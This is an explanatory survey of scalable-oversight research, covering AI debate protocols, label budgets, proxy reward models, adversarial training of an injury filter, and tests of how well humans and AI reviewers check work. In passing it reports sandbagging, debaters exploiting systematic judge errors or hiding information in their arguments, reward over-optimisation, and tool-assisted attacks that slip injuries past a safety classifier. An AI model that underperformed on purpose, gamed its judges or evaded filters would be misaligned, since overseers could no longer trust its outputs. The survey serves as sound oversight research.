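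Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten further subclaims, he is off by about one percentage point. Alice cannot point to an estimate that is clearly wrong, so she earns almost nothing.

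This protection also makes some true arguments lose. If a conclusion depends on every subclaim being true, Bob can defeat it by casting slight doubt on each one. Alice can count on winning with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it. An argument is stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, where ρ is a limit set in advance. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical claims, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

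The first version of this work, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The corrected theorem guarantees good results on average rather than on every question, and Bob's strategy depends on which Alice he faces. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by repeatedly consulting the true answers, which nobody could do in practice. Bob's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims, about 11 billion for ten and more than 10⁹¹ for 99.

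### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Both sides have agreed in advance how the subclaims decide the main claim, for example by majority. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in Alice's marks, and if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

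Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob, without knowing which those are, can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of finding one she is wrong about.

The sensitivity is the inverse of that chance, so here it is about 4. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one bad paper would have overturned it and the sensitivity would be 50. If she had said that all 99 did, the sensitivity would be about 2.

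This measure, called fractional block sensitivity, also works for rules other than majority voting. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of mistakes large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If there are enough mistakes to overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one.

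A false subclaim must itself rest on mistakes, so Bob has the same chance again at every level. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, one debate exposes a lie with probability of at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 1,000 repetitions give roughly a 63 per cent chance of catching Alice, and 3,070 give 95 per cent. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. The table shows the average number of debates needed to catch one lie for different amounts of evidence at each step and different numbers of levels.

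| Papers that Alice says support each claim | Sensitivity | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 | about 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 66 of 99 | about 4 | 64 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 125,000 | about 310 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Final claims in the whole argument | | about 970,000 | 9.5 billion | about 10²⁰ |

Li and colleagues guarantee this for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. Each side also has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does. To use her honest strategy, Alice must be able to answer every subquestion correctly and find a way of arguing that stays under the sensitivity limit.

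If people judged the last claim in every repetition, they would do most of the work. One question would take 3,070 judgements, or about 256 hours at five minutes each. Li and colleagues treat the repetitions mainly as computation, and in principle the debaters could do almost all of it. If Bob can predict human judgements accurately, he can run thousands of random searches against copies of Alice and show the judge only one that ended in a false claim. A single human judgement could then settle the question. The 2023 protocol can also reduce human judgements to one, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree of 9.5 billion claims.

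No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better in total. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, a checker needs at least 0.9ρ^d questions to be right 95 per cent of the time, where d is the number of levels. In the example, that is 922 questions. A checker who asks fewer will rarely look at some small set of final claims where different answers would change the conclusion. The bound applies to the total number of questions asked by the judge and an honest Bob, so it doesn't require people to answer most of them.

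In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater, arguing that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Their checker works with one untrusted system. If the result would stay the same when any fraction ε of the human answers changed, the checker needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. For a result that survives errors in 1 per cent of the answers, that number is a constant times 100. This version assumes that the system cannot break the cryptography the method relies on, and it needs a full description of the computation at the start.

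The same obstacle remains. Earlier work proved that no single-prover method can handle every computation that uses a black box. If one wrong answer in a million can change the result, the checker has to verify essentially all the answers. Chen and colleagues think many tasks could be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this helps only if those people do not make the same mistakes.

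### When the human judge is wrong

Correcting independent human errors takes fairly few extra judgements. Suppose raters wrongly reject 1 per cent of true final claims. Over 3,070 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 31 times, so she would almost always fail under a rule that rejects her after one loss. Having three more people examine each of those 31 claims would remove nearly all the false alarms with fewer than 100 extra judgements. If the raters share a misconception, however, the extra people will confirm the mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

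In a debate, systematic errors are especially dangerous because the debaters influence which questions people see. A dishonest Bob can ignore the random choice and steer the debate towards a true claim that people wrongly reject, and a dishonest Alice can build her case from false claims that people tend to believe. If people misjudge 1 per cent of the 9.5 billion final claims, there are 95 million claims that a dishonest debater could exploit.

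Irving (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob commits to a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions as unreliable, and whenever the judge asks one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters are all-powerful, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

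The remedy depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People might misjudge only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could draw almost all their questions from that 1 per cent. Developers can record these questions but would still have to assume an error rate for them.

One reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply was to get better answers from larger expert teams with more time or, failing that, to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method would base a safety setting on what is useful rather than on what is safe. Another concern was that the questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to mark all the relevant ones as unreliable and defeat Alice even when she is right.

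Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn how the judge decides, one verdict at a time. If the best possible learner would make at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × m, even when the debaters cooperate to find the truth. The paper also gives a learning method that makes at most 16 × k × m mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the supposed right answer after each guess, and k errors in those answers add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms. Debaters learn only whether an argument convinced the judge, so they have less information to correct themselves with.

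The same work shows that debaters can learn the wrong answer even from a perfect judge. In an example with a single yes-or-no question, Bob's designers evaluate his strategies only by how often he would lose in the worst case. All of them score the same, because a strong enough Alice could beat him every time. If Bob uses a strategy that never exposes Alice's mistake, there is a 1 in 4 chance that she starts with a wrong answer and never changes it. If the designers instead count only the debates that Bob could have won, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

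Another objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If the 99 papers in the majority example all relied on the same dataset, the agreed voting rule would still count them as 99 separate pieces of support. Bob could show that individual papers were unsound, but the protocol gives him no way to challenge the rule itself.

These gaps matter for anyone who wants to use debate as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a case for a system trained by debate. It divides a claim about the system's safety into subclaims and lists reasons to doubt each step, along with possible answers. The sketch needs experimental evidence as well as theorems, since a proof that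 honesty is the best strategy does not show that training has produced an honest system. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Irving, who helped write the sketch, identifies systematic human error as one of its weak points. Another is that a debater could hide information in its choice of subclaims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises alignment safety cases in general for mostly trying to justify a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

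## Training experiments with few expert judgements

Debate theorists count the judgements needed to settle one question, but developers training a model need to know how many judgements will make it behave well on all the questions it is given later. The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton asked how much human data alignment will need in the long run. He thought practitioners should care now, because the amount determines how closely people can examine each item. If training takes a lot of data, developers have to delegate the labelling, which means choosing and instructing labellers, checking their work and guarding against people who insert errors on purpose. If it takes only a little, developers can scrutinise every item and perhaps consult the public about it. Hilton worried that careless labelling could spoil a method that was perfect in theory.

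He saw reasons to expect either answer. Larger models learn a task from fewer examples, and telling a model to do what people intend takes very little information if the model already understands that intent. But a reward is a single number, so a model learns little from each one, and people will ask more capable models to do harder and more specialised work that may need its own supervision. He estimated that RLHF at the time took thousands of hours of human feedback. He also expected developers to combine a lot of mediocre data with a little good data, so they would have to decide how to split a budget between the two.

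### Cheap labels and good labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how splitting a budget between good and weak labels affects accuracy. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a reading question is right. They set notional prices of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a weak one, though real expert labels can cost far more than a dollar. A small language model supplied the weak labels after training on 8,000 correct ones. The budget excludes those 8,000 labels because the small model stands in for any cheap, unreliable labeller. Mallen and Belrose then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels first and good labels second. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

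| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a budget of up to about $64, it is best to buy only weak labels. Between that and roughly $1,000, a mixture of weak and good labels works best, and the best mixture at $257 spent roughly half the money on each kind. Above roughly $1,000, nearly all the money should go on good labels. Weak labels took only about 4 per cent of the budget in the $1,025 mixture.

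The mixture works best because the first weak labels help the model far more than the later ones. A budget of $257 buys 257 good labels or 2,570 weak ones. A model of this size can't reliably learn the task from 257 examples, however good they are. Weak labels are right often enough to improve the model, and the budget buys enough of them to teach it nearly everything they can. After that, ten more weak labels add almost nothing, while one good label, which costs the same, can correct a mistake that the weak labels keep repeating.

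Larger models needed fewer good labels, as Hilton expected. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 good labels drew out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but did not do so reliably for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, because OpenAI may have prepared its model for such tests. Good labels mostly show a model which parts of its existing knowledge to use, so a task that requires new knowledge could take many more.

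*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) later found a similar crossover. It trained simple classifiers to sort news articles in African languages by topic, using labelled articles in other African languages as the cheap data. With 25 to 100 labels in the target language, adding the borrowed articles helped as much as having several times as many labels. Beyond a few hundred labels, adding them lowered accuracy. A simple model needed 400 to 800 labels to get within 5 to 10 per cent of its best score, while earlier work had reached a similar level with about 40 labels and a much larger model. Labellers' time and computing power can therefore partly replace each other.

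A large number of cheap labels does not always make up for their lower quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than classifiers trained on the same number of AI labels. Using 11,451 AI labels, which cost less than $0.70 including the trial runs to choose the AI labeller, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The gap probably remained because the AI labeller made some of the same mistakes throughout, and the classifiers learned them.

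The quality of cheap labels can also depend on how the labeller divides its effort. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) used a small model as the labeller, gave it a fixed total number of attempts at a set of maths or coding problems, and kept the correct answers. As training left fewer and harder problems to solve, the labeller could make more attempts at each, which helped it stay useful. This method requires a way to recognise correct answers, which the experiment had in its answer key.

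### Keeping a proxy accurate

Labels on a fixed set of examples become less useful as a model changes, because its outputs drift towards whatever the proxy reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation in 2022. *The Sweet Lesson* reports their finding that larger reward models were less prone to it.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether occasional fresh expert judgements could keep a proxy accurate. They studied the case that concerned Shlegeris, in which experts judge the work well but can judge only a little of it. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a real proposal for an alignment research project and planned the best first experiment. Stronger models played the expert, with Claude Opus 4.1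 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The proxy was based on the model being trained.

They measure each method by the performance gap recovered. The gap is the difference between the model's average expert score before training and the best score it reached when they trained it directly on the expert's scores. For the stories, direct training took roughly 150,000 judgements and raised the average by 39 points. For the plans, it raised the average by 18 points. A method that achieves half the gain from direct training recovers 50 per cent of the gap.

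Ye and Benton first gave the proxy only the expert's grading instructions. Training against it recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans before over-optimisation began, usually within a few hundred training steps.

Ye and Benton then tried to improve the proxy by changing its instructions. The strong model read ten graded pieces and wrote a rubric, a detailed marking scheme, for the proxy to follow. For the stories, they made 20 rubrics, compared each rubric's scores with the expert's on 800 outputs, and kept the three that agreed best. After every 50 steps of training, the expert scored about 100 new outputs. If the average had dropped by more than one standard deviation, they stopped training and made new rubrics.

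With about 3,000 judgements, a fiftieth of the number that direct training used, this recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap for stories. Nearly all the gain came before the second set of rubrics. For plans it also recovered about 35 per cent, no more than the expert's instructions had achieved alone. Ye and Benton think that once a model has trained against a proxy, new instructions do less and less to correct the proxy's judgement.

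Ye and Benton used most of the 3,000 judgements to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation, since writing a rubric takes only ten. They could not easily skip the checks, because the point at which over-optimisation began varied from run to run and the damage was hard to reverse. They also looked for a warning sign that needed fewer judgements. Measuring how well the proxy's scores matched the expert's took around 1,000 judgements, and training against a proxy that matched the expert well could still lower the expert's scores. A formula for predicting the expert's score from each training step nearly always predicted an improvement, even while the score was falling.

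Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better. The expert graded a large first batch of outputs, and the proxy trained on the full critiques until it could reproduce both the expert's scores and the reasoning behind them. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded a new batch from the current model and the proxy trained again, whether or not over-optimisation had appeared. The table compares the methods on the stories and converts judgements to time, assuming a human expert would need half an hour to read and criticise each story.

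| Method | Expert judgements | Gap recovered | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every output | about 150,000 | 100% | 37.5 person-years |
| Fine-tuned proxy, large batches | about 50,000 | 100% | 12.5 person-years |
| Fine-tuned proxy, small batches | about 7,500 | about 80% | 1.9 person-years |
| Rubrics | about 3,000 | up to 35% | 9 months |

For the plans, fine-tuned proxies recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the judgements. For the stories, even batches three times the smallest size recovered only about 80 per cent of the gap. Ye and Benton attribute most of the shortfall to unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might fix.

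Fine-tuning on only a few judgements, though, made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before, and it needed thousands to exceed its original level of agreement. Even the smallest batches began with 3,000 judgements, which would take a human expert 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

The written critiques mattered more than the numerical scores. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores, with as many judgements as the large-batch version, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) had earlier matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarisation with 20 per cent of the samples. But a person usually takes longer to write a critique than to pick a number, so the saving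 in hours is probably smaller than the saving in judgements.

Collecting new expert judgements during training also helped. Ye and Benton took the proxies from successive rounds and used each to train a new copy of the original model. The first-round proxy, which was based only on outputs from the untrained model, did not recover the full gap, whereas the second- and third-round proxies did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well at the start, but after several hundred steps of training the later ones agreed more closely. A developer who uses all the expert judgements before training begins therefore misses the mistakes that training will encourage.

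These figures come from two tasks and one or two runs of each method. The expert was also a model, and its scores for the same story varied by four or five points when it graded the story repeatedly, so it is at least noisy in the way people are. A more serious limitation is that the same expert judged the final results. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of story, a model that learns to write that kind will appear to have improved. The experiments therefore show how to train with fewer expert judgements, but they do not address Bowkis and colleagues' concern that the expert may be wrong.

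A model that is more capable than its supervisors may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that weak supervisors could reliably restore such models' performance, but only by combining imitation of weak examples with reinforcement learning.

### Asking about informative outputs

Evidence since 2016 is mixed on whether it helps to use expensive expert judgements where the proxy's uncertainty is highest. The approach seems sensible, and Amodei and colleagues suggested something similar that year.

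Ye and Benton compared random selection of outputs with two alternatives. One picked the outputs whose proxy scores varied most over ten attempts, and the other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither made the proxy agree more closely with the expert than random selection did. Two rubrics written from the same ten outputs differed more from each other than the selection methods did on average. The test was small, covering only the methods that put feedback in the proxy's instructions, with around 100 outputs to choose from. The disagreement method also saves no judgements, because the expert has to grade an output before anyone can measure the disagreement.

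Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) got a much better result at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from choices between two responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each pair a person would prefer. The system then selected the pair on which those predictions varied most to be judged. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it was useful to compare "positive" with "Neutral" but not "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

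With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, whereas the standard method collected all its choices from the original model first. Asghari and colleagues found that choosing informative pairs added another large gain. They kept performance from collapsing partway through training, a familiar problem with continuous updates, by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

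The projected thousandfold saving, in which a million choices would be as useful as a billion, comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data, so it is much less certain than the tenfold result. The "human" choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model chose the winners in the final evaluation, so any mistakes it makes would count as correct there too.

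Scale may explain the conflicting results. Asghari and colleagues chose among 120 possible pairs for every prompt, thousands of times, using a separate model of the proxy's uncertainty. Ye and Benton chose ten examples for one rubric, and results varied too much between rubrics to show any benefit. At a scale between these two, Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the examples on which their model was least confident. At $257, accuracy went from 77 to 79 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Ziegler told AXRP that labelling the items on which several classifiers disagreed had saved some labels in his project, but too few for the team to report.

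The model's uncertainty may also be the wrong guide if it concerns situations that a good system would never be in. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses this with SURE, a selection rule for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. SURE selects states for reward labeling if the reward model is uncertain about them and the agent could get from them to states that currently look valuable. It performed well with fewer labels than competing selection rules across a variety of tasks.

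### Rare failures and adversarial training

All these experiments measure average quality, which rare failures barely change. Suppose one story in 10,000 is disastrous and scores 0 where an ordinary one scores 60. The average falls by 0.006 points, far too little to notice when the expert's scores for a single story vary by four or five points. An expert who read 7,500 randomly chosen outputs during training would have a 47 per cent chance of never seeing such a failure, leaving the proxy no example to learn from. Testing one story for each of Ye and Benton's 150 test prompts would probably miss it too, since 150 clean results would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 2 per cent of stories were disastrous.

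A failure matters little in a short story, because the reader can throw a bad one away. In a high-stakes setting, developers have to look for failures rather than wait for them. In adversarial training, they search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the method at Redwood Research in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the filtering experiment mentioned earlier. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier blocked the new sentence if it seemed to describe a character being injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because ordinary people can recognise them but no program can check for them definitively. Every label therefore took human time, as it would for most real failures.

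After training a first classifier on ordinary labelled snippets, the team attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries that the classifier would miss, which added about 1,500 labelled snippets to the training data. GPT-3 then paraphrased those snippets, and people labelled the paraphrases that got past the classifier, adding about 12,500 more. For the last 4,900, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. To make the comparison fair, the team trained every classifier on the same total of 166,210 snippets, replacing ordinary ones with adversarial ones after each round.

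The first classifier was already very reliable on ordinary stories. The team labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 of the sentences that got through the filter would contain an injury, roughly 800 times fewer than without it. Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold, which blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being injurious. The filter rejected a quarter of harmless sentences, but people liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones. Such a strict filter would probably reduce performance more for an agent that has to find one correct action, whereas a story can continue in many equally good ways.

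Adversarial training did not measurably improve that rate. The final classifier also missed two injuries, and the one trained after the first round of attacks missed three. The four classifiers' estimated failure rates ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 in 100,000, with margins of error wide enough to cover the differences. Confirming an improvement from 3.0 to 2.2 would take several million labelled snippets. The team had labelled every test snippet at least twice, which took about as much labelling as the training data, and still could not tell the classifiers apart.

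The extra effort did make the classifier more resistant to the kinds of attack the team had trained on. With the tool, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to fool the final classifier, compared with 13 for the first. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The examples they found also seemed somewhat less violent. Even so, an attacker using the tool could still expect to get an injury past the filter in about half an hour.

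Follow-up work made the result look weaker. In Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team reported that the classifier had not learned its adversarial examples properly. At an ordinary 50 per cent threshold, it rated more than 99 per cent of one set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most such examples contained injuries. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher also produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter. Ziegler wrote that the team's first announcement had been too positive.

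Ziegler's explanations mostly concern how the team used its human effort. It had asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had been killed the day before. As a result, the classifier saw few blatant injuries of the kind that later fooled it. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so the contractors could repeat the same few tricks. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks rather than the injuries. He would have preferred many small batches, with retraining after each. Ye and Benton's results on fresh judgements also support this, though they concern average quality.

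Ziegler did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have worked. One flaw was that the classifier could cause a "catastrophe" just by misunderstanding a sentence. The failures that worry him most, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre to deceive its operators, take skill and many deliberate steps. A model might learn to avoid those more easily than it learns to spot every ambiguous injury. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, where each attempt would no longer take contractors' time.

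## Experiments on how reliably humans and AI models check work

Ye and Benton's experiments treated the expert's verdict as correct, and the residual error formula uses the detection rate as an input. To measure how often real checkers are right, experimenters need work whose faults are already known, so they have mostly used exam questions, planted errors and games with a clear winner.

### Sandwiching

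If a system knows more than the people checking it, those people cannot tell whether they approved the right answers. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who then score the result.

Bowman and colleagues tested it in 2022 with the exam questions and short stories described earlier. People who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone.

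Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right than those who asked it once or not at all. A replication showed the same pattern. A less encouraging explanation for the original results may be that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

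Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70 per cent right on any set of questions. A participant who answers those 40 and copies the model on the other 60 scores 82, without ever spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning. If the model were right 98 per cent of the time, the same strategy would beat the model alone by less than one point. This strategy does not explain the results on the short stories, where the participants and the model may have contributed different skills.

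### What a judge has to beat

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

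Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, since a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. In practice, people ask an AI system for the answer it considers right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement, called open consultancy, with weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model's own answer was wrong, and worse when it was right.

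A judge who accepts every answer from the model is exactly as accurate as the model. To do better, the judge must correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers does worse than the model if they reject more than 10 per cent of its right ones. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to 0.3 per cent. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

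### People who already know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two such tests themselves. They were worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who evaluate an AI system often know or can guess what it has said, and expect it to be right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked the model directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The paper names GPT-4 as the model in one place and GPT-3.5 in others. Each participant guessed alone, then questioned the model freely and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. Half began by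 reading two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which is roughly a one-round debate.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying its direct answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

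The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions that participants faced, and participants got 72 of those right. But their overall score implies that participants got roughly 100 questions wrong where the model's direct answer was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 40, the participant had caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. In another 20, the model had happened to support the right answer during the conversation. Careful questioning therefore corrected about a fifth of the model's wrong answers, and would probably correct fewer if the model's false answers were consistent.

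Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong. But participants who had not read them were more confident in the model's answers, and because those answers were usually right, their stated probabilities were closer to the truth overall. A method that helps people detect the model's mistakes can therefore get a worse average score.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

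The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74 per cent. Participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread, although they spent about 1,700 hours on research if everyone used the full 20 minutes. Ten other people, who did the same research without seeing any AI answer, scored 73 per cent on average.

The list may have failed because many of its questions were poor. Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged only about 40 per cent of them likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction. The list may also have distracted people from their own line of enquiry. In the first batch of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. That gap disappeared in a second batch of 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, although a real difference could easily go undetected in a batch that small.

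Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the $15 bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever participants found support for one of GPT-4's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. In the paper's Lojban example, GPT-4 breaks a sentence into parts and translates each one. A reader could confirm several of those translations without checking the one that decides the answer.

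Differences in individual skill were much larger than the effect of any method. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90 and 88 per cent, above all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Recchia and colleagues tried to capture what the best two did by training GPT-4o on 72 records of their research. The trained model produced similar research notes for 362 new questions, but GPT-4o answered no better with those notes than when asked directly.

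These experiments show that 20 minutes of motivated research by a non-expert can have almost no value as a check, so it is unsafe to assume a detection rate from the time spent. Better assistance might still work, because the experiments tested two simple kinds of help, using models that are now old, and only on questions with two possible answers.

### What each extra look catches

Recchia and colleagues gave everyone in each experiment about the same amount of time, so their results do not show how detection changes with effort. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured this relationship for an AI reviewer on a narrow task.

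The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in each faulty brief, such as a number from an earlier period or one with its digits swapped. The reviewer could check figures only by looking up one line at a time in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief. Lijo then tested the reviewer on 25 faulty briefs at each fixed number of lookups.

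| Lookups per brief | Faulty briefs caught | Gain per added lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 1 | 32% | 32 points |
| 3 | 48% | 8 points |
| 9 | 100% | about 9 points |

The reviewer got the most from its first lookup because it chose well, finding the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. Nine lookups find one error if the reviewer uses them all on one faulty brief, but about three if it spreads them over nine faulty briefs. With only 25 briefs per level, though, the true share of errors found with one lookup could be from about 15 to 54 per cent.

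Some errors were also much easier to catch than others. Across levels with at least one lookup, the reviewer caught 89 per cent of figures copied from another company, which appear twice in the brief, and 44 to 67 per cent of each other kind of error.

Lijo also tested how much checking the reviewer would choose to do. In the instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours lost. A full check of nine lookups therefore takes 27 minutes, while skipping it loses, on average, 600 minutes times the chance that the brief is wrong. The break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, and above it a full check is better than no check.

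The reviewer followed this calculation closely. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2 per cent of briefs were wrong, it usually checked nothing. At 5 per cent it checked every line in about half of the reviews, and from 10 per cent upwards it always did. It hardly ever chose a partial check, even though at a 5 per cent error rate one lookup reduces the expected loss to about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none. On these figures, a single lookup is better than no check once the error rate is above about 1.6 per cent.

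False confidence in the drafter did much more damage. In one test, 30 per cent of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the model reviewing them that only 3 per cent were. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. None did when the model knew the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes per brief and lost 135. Telling the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

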